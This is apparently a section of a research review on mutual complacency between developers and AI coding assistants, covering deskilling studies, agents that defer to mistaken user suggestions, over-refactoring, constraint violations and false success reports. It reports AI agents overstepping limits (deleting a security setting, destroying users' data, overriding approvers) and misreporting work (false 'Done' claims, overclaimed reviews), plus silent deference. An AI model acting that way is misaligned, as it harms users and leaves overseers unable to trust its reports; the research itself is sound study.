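There is good evidence that assistants write insecure code and that people miss many of the flaws, but little direct evidence that people miss more of them the longer they use an assistant. Perry and colleagues studied a single session. Sandoval and colleagues gave students two weeks, but compared their finished programs rather than their attention at the start and end. Jha and colleagues surveyed 142 studies and concluded that evidence is still limited on how sustained use affects experienced engineers' ability to audit security-critical code.

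Bappy and colleagues asked participants about changes over time, and the answers were divided. One said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and admitted overlooking things and no longer reading line by line. This plainly describes the first premise, but it is one person's recollection.

Bappy and colleagues also compared developers who had started work before AI tools were common with those who had used them throughout their careers, and found no clear difference in security performance. Only two of the 14 developers succeeded, so the comparison was unlikely to detect a difference. It also grouped developers by when they entered the profession, which is a poor guide to how long or how heavily each had used an assistant.

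Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands, which is closer to the evidence needed, but this finding concerns permission prompts within one session, not flaws in code over months. A better study would plant security flaws in an agent's changes over several months and compare developers who work with the agent to developers who only review the same changes.

The security experiments so far have counted flaws, not the assistant's warnings about them, so they leave the assistant's half of the loop untested.

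## Loss of programming skill

A developer who reads every line of a change will still miss a defect they can't recognise. The chance that a check finds a defect, *d* in the earlier formula for when a check is worth making, depends on skill as well as attention. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did. If long use of an assistant erodes skill, even careful developers will miss more defects, and the assistant will seem better than it is.

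Lower skill can also be a reason to check less. In the earlier payment example, a 20-minute review saved an hour on average. If the reviewer's chance of catching the defect falls from 50% to 10%, the average saving drops to 12 minutes, less than the review takes. A developer who knows this would be right to skip the review, so the loop could continue without any misplaced trust, while one who doesn't would keep reviewing and feel safer than they should.

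The evidence on skill loss covers only developers. None of it measures whether an assistant objects less to a developer whose skill has declined.

### Three reasons to miss the same defect

Suppose three developers carefully review the retry that charged the shop's customers twice.

The first developer never formed this skill because they have always let an assistant write the code that communicates with other companies' systems. They never learned that a payment can go through even when its confirmation is lost, so the retry looks harmless to them.

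The second developer spent years tracking down such failures but has left them to an agent for the past two years. They could still explain the danger if asked, but through disuse they have lost the skill of noticing it when they read a diff.

The third developer works on payment systems every week but has never read this shop's code, most of which an agent wrote. They know that repeating a payment is dangerous, but not that this retry runs the whole checkout again. They still have their general programming skill but don't know this codebase.

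A developer who never learned a skill needs teaching, one whose skill has declined needs practice, and one who doesn't understand a particular piece of code may need only an afternoon with it. Discussions of AI often conflate these problems. *Agents That Teach* (2026) separates skill atrophy, the decline of an unpractised ability, from "knowledge debt", which builds up when an agent changes code in ways the developer doesn't fully understand. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines people as deskilled if, once the assistance stops, they make worse decisions than they would have if they had never had it. By that definition, a junior developer who improves more slowly because of AI is deskilled, even though they have lost no skill they once had.

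### Learning a library with and without AI

The best evidence on skills that never form is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial conducted at Anthropic and through its fellowship programme. The 52 participants used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the trial was of experienced programmers learning something new.

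Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could produce complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took, without AI help, a 27-point quiz on Trio.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (*p* = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks, with a median of three compared to one, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that fixing those errors taught them how the library works.

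The assistant did not make people significantly faster. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so the 35-minute limit may have hidden part of the assistant's advantage.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
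|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the second task | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or verify code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

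The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, and the other twelve about 33%. Judging by the overall gap, the first twelve did roughly as well as people without AI. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a randomised school trial that gives some causal support. A standard chatbot lowered pupils' marks in later mathematics exams taken without AI, but a version that gave hints did not.

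The people who repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or verify their code took the longest and learned the least, although they may have asked for help because they were already struggling. Based on their scores, it seems that a developer can put a lot of effort into checking code with an assistant without getting better at checking it alone.

The trial lasted about an hour, and participants did not need Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because agents require less of the developer, but the trial did not include agents.

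### Knowing one's own code

Developers used to know their own code because they had written it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much of that knowledge developers still gain when a chat assistant helps. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with the assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked participants to find them.

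| | Wrote it alone | Used the assistant | Had never seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Correct code wrongly marked, as a share of all markings | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Not knowing the code therefore made each error harder to find and more than doubled the search time, which lowers *d* and raises *c* in the formula. Working with the assistant did much less harm. It cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15 and lengthened the later search by only half a minute, so on programs this small it saved far more time than it added. But participants also missed more errors with it, and those who relied heavily on generated code and copied the task description into their prompts did worse.

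Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they had produced with the assistant. Remembering the original helps when an agent later breaks a program the developer knows well, but not when the defect was there from the start, because the developer has no correct version to remember.

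People seem to know less about their code after using a coding agent than after using a chatbot. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 computer science students as they built a browser game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished sooner and produced more accurate games, but they did much worse on questions about their own code.

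All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from better code. Among students whose first version was equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. With the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less, so an employer who judged them by their output would not see the difference.

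People who program with AI help seem to take in less of the code at the start, rather than forget it faster afterwards. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help on a coding assessment with 26 who did not. The AI group scored higher on the assessment (89% against 69%) but recalled less of the work immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). After 48 hours, the recall figures were 39% and 52%, so the gap had hardly changed.

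In larger projects, developers' ignorance of their own code can grow unnoticed. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 blog posts and other practitioner sources, found that it builds up while the code works and the tests pass. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) knowingly put off understanding code that worked. When it later failed, one gave the bug to the AI to analyse and fix, then ran the tests again. The program may then work, but the developer understands it no better than before and has another reason to ask the AI next time.

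### Practised developers

Whether experienced developers lose existing skills is much less certain. To find out, a study would have to test them without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar developers who did not use it. None of the 2026 studies that follow professionals does this.

Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of editor records from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote and deleted much more code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked professional engineers about their work over time and reports a modest shift towards verification. Neither study measured what the developers could do unaided. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), this is a general problem because experiments can measure how skills form but are small, while usage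 records cover huge numbers of people but show only the skills they already use.

Some kinds of practice seem to be disappearing. Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugger, read documentation or reviewed pull requests, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. This preserves an important part of their practice if they do it themselves, but may not if they paste the error into an assistant.

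*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI built software as quickly as people whose AI use was more structured. When both groups had to maintain software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the other. The difference is large, but it appeared after a single project. It probably reflects how well people knew the work, and provides little evidence about skills built up over a career.

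Yao covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she looked for signs of it in practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick debugging retries. Among users who had not reached two elite competitions that ban AI, signs one standard deviation stronger were associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain.

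Among users who had reached those competitions, a shift towards the AI pattern had no clear link with rating gains. Recent entrants to one of them whose practice had shifted further tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though that result was borderline (*p* = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. The shift in practice habits did not closely match the timing of either GitHub Copilot's or ChatGPT's release, so AI may not be the whole cause. Because the ratings track how fast people improve, the study is better evidence about skills that form slowly than about skills that fade.

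Evidence of a measured decline in skill among experienced professionals has to come from outside software. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Their clinics had introduced AI that detects possible growths during colonoscopies, but the doctors still did some procedures without it. In those procedures, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of patients in the three months after the AI was introduced, down from 28.4% in the three months before.

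The study was not randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully once they had got used to having help.

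The endoscopy case is a warning for software developers, but the size of the drop does not transfer to programming. An endoscopist has to spot a growth as it passes on a screen, while a developer can reread a diff, run the code and write a test. But the endoscopists kept doing colonoscopies throughout. A developer who hands whole tasks to an agent gives up most of the practice and may lose more skill as a result.

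Taking AI away does not always reveal a decline in skill. Yao cites a study of call-centre staff who worked faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it. Yao also summarises a three-month experiment in which senior patent lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. Results may be similarly mixed in software development, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that the causal evidence there is still pending.

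### Developers who limit their own use

Many people learning to program know about these risks and try to protect themselves. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil and found that most decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". They reviewed output before accepting it, refused code they did not understand, asked the AI for explanations and kept practising by hand.

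If juniors followed this rule strictly, it would block much of the loop, because they would never accept code they couldn't check. Their accounts suggest they don't always follow it strictly. Some described finishing tasks in languages they had not mastered and with libraries they had never used. One developer on a financial project let AI implement a rule that the developer didn't understand. The client noticed the error, and the team had to undo operations. That developer was one of three whose deadlines already assumed they would use AI.

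Nearly all of the 13 interviewees said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that it had happened to them. Interviews can't establish whether they are right about themselves, though they could be, since people who volunteer for such an interview may be unusually careful.

Senior colleagues may not notice the gaps either. In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors said they had stopped asking seniors how to implement things and now asked about business rules and architecture. Those are better questions, but basic questions also helped seniors see what a junior didn't know.

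Students at the University of California, Berkeley, describe similar habits in *Managing AI dependency* (Harlan, Ly and Tsai, 2026). The eight-month study of how they use AI was done for DORA, Google's research programme on software development. Some students tried problems themselves before asking for help, or alternated between assisted and unassisted work. One had gone back to writing simple loops by hand, and others stayed on free subscriptions to avoid being tempted by stronger models.

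Harlan and colleagues call this encouraging, and it is evidence against the idea that students gradually become dependent without noticing. But they did not test what the students could do alone, or report how many kept to their rules. The trial by Shen and Tamkin gives some reason to think that asking for explanations works. It is harder to know whether people keep asking under deadline pressure, when the assistant has been right for months.

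### If assistants check better than people

Programmers have given up skills before without much regret. Few can still write the machine code that a compiler produces, and hardly anyone thinks they should. If assistants become better than people at finding defects, programmers might also give up the skill of checking code.

This argument is strong for most changes. Suppose that automated review leaves a defect in one change in 1,000, and that a skilled developer would find half of those defects. If a missed defect does harm equal to 100 hours of work, reading a change saves three minutes on average, so a 20-minute reading isn't worthwhile. But if the harm equals 10,000 hours, as it might for a leak of customers' data, the same reading saves five hours on average. A developer whose detection rate had fallen to 10% would save only one hour. Better automated review reduces the number of changes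 on which human skill matters, but that skill can still matter a great deal on the changes that remain.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. A better automated checker makes human skill less useful while the checker works, so the organisation lets more of it lapse. These are simulated results for the weakest and strongest of three checkers:

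| Errors detected | Weakest checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

Over the long run, the organisation with the strongest checker misses fewer errors, 8.8% against 15.0%, even though the checker is out of action a fifth of the time in the model. People who would accept the loss of programming skill are therefore right about total errors, but under their approach the errors cluster when the checker fails.

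A software company can handle an obvious failure better than most organisations because it can usually postpone a release until the checker is back. Gan and Gan agree that the reserve of human skill can be small, or even zero, where work can wait or a second independent check is available. But a company can't always wait, for instance when attackers are already using a security hole.

A checker that keeps running but cannot detect a certain kind of defect is more dangerous than one that stops, because nobody knows to wait. Two checks can also fail together if they rely on the same false information. In the shop, an automated reviewer that read the saved note that attributed the timeouts to the database might approve the retry for the same reason the agent wrote it. A high average detection rate would not protect against that defect, but a developer who understood payments might catch it.

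A company also cannot rebuild the skill on the day it needs it. If reviewers lose 10% of their ability each month without practice, and new training takes four months to help, they would have to start about 37% above the required level to stay above it until then. Some industries therefore require regular practice. A reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Gan and Gan suggest a similar minimum of unaided checking for people who review automated work, based on the share of errors they need to catch rather than on hours worked.

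## Assistants that go along with mistaken requests

When a developer misdiagnoses a bug, an assistant that objects can still prevent the wrong fix. The loop's third premise is that assistants often don't object, which removes a failure cue. Researchers can test this by giving an agent a task and a wrong idea about how to do it. But they script the user's side, so these tests don't cover the fourth premise, that careless approval makes an agent more deferential.

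### Adding bad advice to a benchmark

Programmers call it an "XY problem" when someone who needs help with problem Y asks instead about X, a solution they have already settled on. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo when the real problem is a rattling engine.

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, turned existing benchmarks into tests of how agents handle such requests. They gave a language model each coding task with its correct solution and asked for a plausible suggestion that would lead to a wrong fix. They then added the suggestion to the task as if it came from the user. It began with "I think" and was advice rather than an order, so an agent could ignore it and still do what the user wanted. The files and the grading stayed the same.

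One task came from Django, a framework for building websites, and involved a bug that allowed usernames to end in a line break. The correct fix was to tighten the check on usernames. The added suggestion was to remove the stray characters in the login forms instead, on the claim that the forms were at fault and the check was working as designed.

Let *S*₀ be an agent's score on the original tasks and *S*₁ its score with the suggestions added. The relative change is

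(*S*₁ − *S*₀) / *S*₀.

Gemini 3.1 Pro originally solved 60 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench (67.4%). With the bad suggestions, it solved 32 (36.0%), a relative drop of about 47%.

### From no loss to almost half

Wu, Li and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks, and scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations. Three of the benchmarks involve coding or command-line work. In the two SWE-bench sets, agents have to fix bugs or add features in existing software projects, and the Pro set has longer tasks.

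| Relative change in score | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −46.7% | −10.9% | −30.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −34.4% | −9.2% | −20.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −20.0% | −10.5% | +2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −9.1% | −16.1% | −16.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | −24.2% | −20.5% | −16.5% |

The one exception was on SWE-bench Pro, where Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 63.0% of tasks with the suggestions and 61.5% without. Wu, Li and colleagues think the suggestions prompted it to explore the code, but the difference is three tasks out of 200 and could be due to chance. On the three benchmarks outside coding, the losses ranged from 6.0% to 37.2%.

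Chance also affects a second measure, the share of previously solved tasks that an agent fails after bad advice. Wu, Li and colleagues attribute this share entirely to the advice. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 failed about a quarter of the tasks it had solved before, but its overall score fell by only 9.1%, so it must have solved roughly a third of the tasks it had failed before. Bad advice is unlikely to have helped that often, so many of these changes were probably ordinary variation between runs. The change in the overall score is a more reliable measure of the advice's effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the same benchmark are much too lopsided to be explained by ordinary variation, since it failed 30 tasks it had solved before and solved only two it had failed.

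The ranking of models is less certain than the general finding. Wu, Li and colleagues describe Opus 4.8 as generally the most resistant. But on Terminal-Bench, Claude and GPT received suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, while each Gemini model received its own suggestions, which may have been especially plausible to it. On SWE-bench Verified, where Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote all the suggestions, Opus 4.8 lost more than any of the Gemini models, though on a smaller sample of tasks.

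Agents sometimes solved the task even after accepting bad advice. When the researchers ordered agents to follow every suggestion exactly, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 60.6%. Wu, Li and colleagues attribute this to the tests the agents ran, which exposed the wrong fix. Some suggestions may also have been fairly harmless.

### Failing to notice and failing to speak

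An agent that follows a wrong suggestion may not have noticed the mistake, or it may have noticed and kept quiet. To tell these apart, Wu, Li and colleagues had a language model label the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning.

When agents complied, they mostly accepted the suggestion as fact without evaluating it, in from 53.5% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 89.3% for GPT 5.5. Agents voiced doubt but complied anyway in 2.1% to 19.0% of cases, with Opus 4.8 doing so most often. They appealed to the user's authority in less than 10% of cases. Most of this deference looks like a failure to check, though the labels depend on what the agents wrote, which may leave out some of what influenced them.

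Agents also presented the user's idea as their own. In the Django task, one agent wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem", but that theory came from the added suggestion. On SWE-bench Verified, such first-person claims more than doubled when the researchers added suggestions. A developer who reads such a claim could mistake a repetition of their own theory for independent confirmation.

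Assistants failed to speak up more often in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark where a simulated customer proposes a useless remedy, such as upgrading to business class to resolve a complaint. The three Gemini models identified the problem in their private reasoning in about 92% of conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro never told the customer in 23.0% of those conversations, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 30.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33.8%.

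An agent that said nothing about the mistake could still ignore the advice and do the right thing. A developer in the customer's position would then get working code but continue to believe the mistaken theory, and might apply it to the next task.

Some agents objected at first and then gave in. One told a customer that it could not refund a completed flight. The customer asked if the agent was calling them a liar and demanded a supervisor. The agent transferred the call, although under its rules there was nothing for a supervisor to approve.

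Other studies have found that models can recognise a mistake but fail to act on that knowledge. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five code models a confident but wrong diagnosis of bugs in short Python programs. When asked separately, the models usually judged the diagnosis to be wrong, yet they repaired fewer programs with it than with a correct one. The open-source models also did worse with the wrong diagnosis than with none.

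Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway. However, each model judged the diagnosis in a separate exchange from the repair, so the models may be able to evaluate a diagnosis when asked but often not do so while repairing code. The researchers also asked only about wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have got a perfect score.

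Mao, Qian and colleagues' *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) gives clearer cases of agents acting against what they had recognised. The researchers falsely blamed agents for faults in correct work and withheld the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In one case, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate setting. The agent recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but deleted it anyway and caused an outage. The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that supported the work.

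### What a warning repaired

A reminder should help if agents can evaluate a suggestion but often don't. Wu, Li and colleagues added one to the system instructions, the standing text an agent receives before the user's request. They warned the agent that users may propose a solution that misses their real problem, and told it to evaluate suggestions critically. In a second version, they quoted the exact bad suggestion and told the agent to ignore it.

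| Relative change in score | No warning | General warning | Suggestion named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −46.7% | −18.3% | −3.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | −34.4% | −16.4% | −3.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | −20.0% | +1.7% | +4.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10.9% | −11.1% | +1.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash | −9.2% | −6.7% | −0.8% |
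| Customer service, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.9% | −15.0% | −0.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 3.5 Flash | −37.2% | −20.1% | −1.8% |
| Customer service, Gemini 3.7 Flash | −26.5% | −7.3% | −6.5% |

The general warning eliminated more than half of the loss on Terminal-Bench for all three models, but did little on SWE-bench Verified. One possible reason is that an agent that doubts a developer's theory about a large codebase still has to find the real cause. A warning that named the suggestion recovered most of the loss, which is good evidence that the bad advice caused it. But that warning can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing the user's mistake in advance.

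Instructions also helped agents point out problems. Some simulated customers insisted on the useless remedy until the agent explained why it would not work. With these customers, the Gemini models failed to mention a problem they had recognised 15% to 26% of the time. The rate fell to between 8% and 10% when the models had system instructions to expect insistence and explain their reasoning.

Wu, Li and colleagues tested the warnings only with bad suggestions, so it is unknown how often a warned agent would object to good ones. Suppose a developer is right about 90 bugs in 100, and a warned agent objects to half of the wrong diagnoses and 5% of the right ones. It would make five justified objections and four or five mistaken ones. A developer who found almost half of the objections wrong might reasonably start ignoring them, which would weaken the failure cue that the warning was meant to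 restore.

### Agents that keep refactoring

A request can also be mistaken because there is nothing useful left to do. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues tested this with refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They chose 50 short algorithm programs and 10 highly graded student projects, all in Java. A simulated developer asked an agent to refactor each one and kept asking for more, for ten turns in total, but could not say what to change or why.

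The agents were Codex and Claude Code, running five models between them. An agent left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns. These are the results for the algorithm programs. A first stop at turn 10 can also mean that the agent never stopped.

| Model | Average first turn without an edit | Lines changed before then, relative to the original program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 times |
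| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 times |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 times |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 times |

The first round of edits was often worthwhile. Standard measures of code quality improved sharply after it and then levelled off, while the agents kept adding code. On the much larger student projects, the edits before the first stop amounted to 47% to 88% of the original code.

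An agent that stopped editing could start again later. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithm programs, but later resumed and changed a further 6.7 times the original number of lines. Needless edits like these make more work for developers, who have to read every new diff even if the code is no better.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited code in the same turn in which they said it needed no changes. On the student projects, Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns in which it made such a statement. That figure is doubtful because the researchers identified the statements by searching for keywords. Across the study, the search flagged roughly 600 turns, about 170 of which included edits. The researchers counted those 170 as errors when they measured the search's accuracy, but as contradictions when they measured the agents' behaviour. Some may be neither. For example,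 an agent might improve one function and describe the rest as already clean.

The simulated developer was deliberately demanding, and few real developers would ask ten times without giving a reason. An agent might also take a repeated request as a sign that the user wants more changes, but it could still have said that it saw nothing worth changing before it went ahead. When agents left the code alone, they explicitly declined in 83% of cases and asked for a concrete goal in 61%, so they could object. GPT-5.5 still over-edited at higher reasoning effort in a smaller test, and agents also kept editing when the requests imitated those of experienced developers.

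*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested code models on 270 impossible requests, such as to use a software package that doesn't exist or to implement a mathematically impossible algorithm. The models wrote code with no real basis for 54% of the requests and correctly refused 31%. Larger models were better at recognising impossible algorithms, but not at recognising invented packages.

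### Disobedience in real sessions

Developers' most common complaint about agents is that they ignore instructions, so excessive obedience is not the whole problem. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. An episode could involve more than one kind of breakdown.

| Kind of breakdown | Share of episodes |
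|---|---|
| Agent violated the developer's explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Gave an inaccurate report of its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command or used the wrong target | 2.9% |

Some violations were small, as when a developer asked for a minimal database change and the agent began a full migration. Others did serious damage. One agent, asked to help set up passwordless login, made a cloud configuration change that destroyed existing users' data. It then proposed another change that would have deleted the accounts again.

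Tang and colleagues attribute about 74% of the constraint violations to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. These violations made up 49% of episodes with command-line agents and 32% of those with assistants inside an editor. Their share grew over time, although breakdowns overall became less frequent.

These are percentages of breakdowns, not of all sessions. Most sessions go reasonably well, and a language model gave 87.5% of the sessions in Baumann and colleagues' collection a success rating of 50 or more. About 90% of the breakdowns made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust but did not damage the system. However, in 91% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and it corrected itself unprompted in only 3%. Damage therefore stayed low partly because developers were paying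 attention.

This is strong evidence against the idea that agents do whatever they are told. It can't show that deference is rare, though, because a developer with a mistaken theory has no reason to object when the agent agrees. The agent that added the retry to the shop's checkout would not have appeared in the data until the developer discovered the double charges and complained to it.

### Following the diagnosis but not the limits

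The same agent can accept a developer's diagnosis too readily and still disregard the developer's limits. Suppose the shop's developer had also told the agent not to touch the payment code. The agent might still accept the theory about the database, then edit the payment code when that was the easiest way to make a test pass. An agent that puts finishing the task first would tend to do both, because accepting the diagnosis is a quick way to finish and obeying the limit makes finishing harder.

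Two studies support this explanation. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents on requests that they could fulfil only by overriding someone else's authority, such as an approver's sign-off. Almost all the violations happened after the agent had read the relevant rule, and in most of the runs examined it had also written the rule down. Agents also broke a rule more often when it appeared in a workplace document than when the user stated it. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found that a stronger drive to complete tasks led to more violations when the rules made the task impossible. Most coding requests leave a permitted way to finish, so the violation rates in these studies probably don't apply to everyday work.

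Forgetting may also contribute. *ContextCov* (2026), a paper on enforcing project rules, distinguishes agents that overlook a rule from those that override it to finish the task or match nearby code. An agent has to accept a diagnosis only once, but it has to follow a limit in every action, so it has many chances to slip. If an agent had a 1% chance of breaking a limit at each step, it would break it at least once in 63% of tasks with 100 steps.

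An agent's promise to respect a limit is not good evidence that it will. In all ten trials of an experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, agreed to open files one at a time and then took a shortcut.

The two habits affect the loop differently. A developer who catches an agent breaking a rule has seen it fail and may watch it more closely, but gets no such warning when the agent accepts a wrong diagnosis. A developer could therefore think of an agent as stubborn after arguing with it all week about its edits, even though it never questioned their theory of the bug.

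### False reports of success

Developers can treat a violated constraint as a sign of failure only if they find out about it. In about 28% of the inaccurate reports that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had also violated a constraint, typically while claiming to have satisfied it. The final reports in *Unfinished-Bench* also often omitted violations.

Such reports are common even when nobody has complained. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agent had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after a challenge, 69% overstated the success of the work.

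Many of these claims came with real work and passing tests. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request was still unfinished. Another added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the routine discarded every command because each began with a comment. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors. Anyone who read only the report would have counted the task as a success.

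Agents also overstate how much they have checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 different models to review sets of files, some with planted defects, and to report the scope of their review. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose that it hadn't.

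The researchers designed the reviews to be demanding, so these rates may not apply to shorter tasks. Still, agents completed 366 reviews and falsely claimed to have completed another 409, so fewer than half of their claims of completion were true.

Falsely claiming a full review hides a sign of failure from the developer, much as deferring to a mistaken user does. It is not deference, though, because the prompts contained no opinion for the agent to agree with. Agents that made this false claim missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for those that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their reports gave the developer a reason to keep looking.

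## Evidence that the two sides reinforce each other

Complacency is mutual only if the assistant's agreement makes the developer check less and the developer's light checking makes the assistant more agreeable. Researchers have studied both effects, but mostly separately and with chatbots.

### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how an assistant's agreement affects people debugging code. They gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs, one that predicted income and one that predicted wine quality. Each contained four planted errors, such as training data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to debug each program, one with a chatbot designed to endorse their ideas about what was wrong and the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them.

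Students using the corrective chatbot achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions. Those using the agreeable one achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Before and after each task, the students rated how confident they were in 12 statements about the program. The corrective chatbot weakened their wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one left them largely intact. Neither chatbot significantly affected beliefs that were already correct.

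Students spent about 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice from the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% from the corrective one. One student asked about a fault the program didn't have, received irrelevant code and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", the student said afterwards.

However, the students acted on advice from both chatbots about equally often, and their questions contained misconceptions at similar rates. They did worse with the agreeable chatbot because its advice was worse, with no sign that they had become less vigilant. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant's agreement makes light checking more harmful, but not that it makes people check less.

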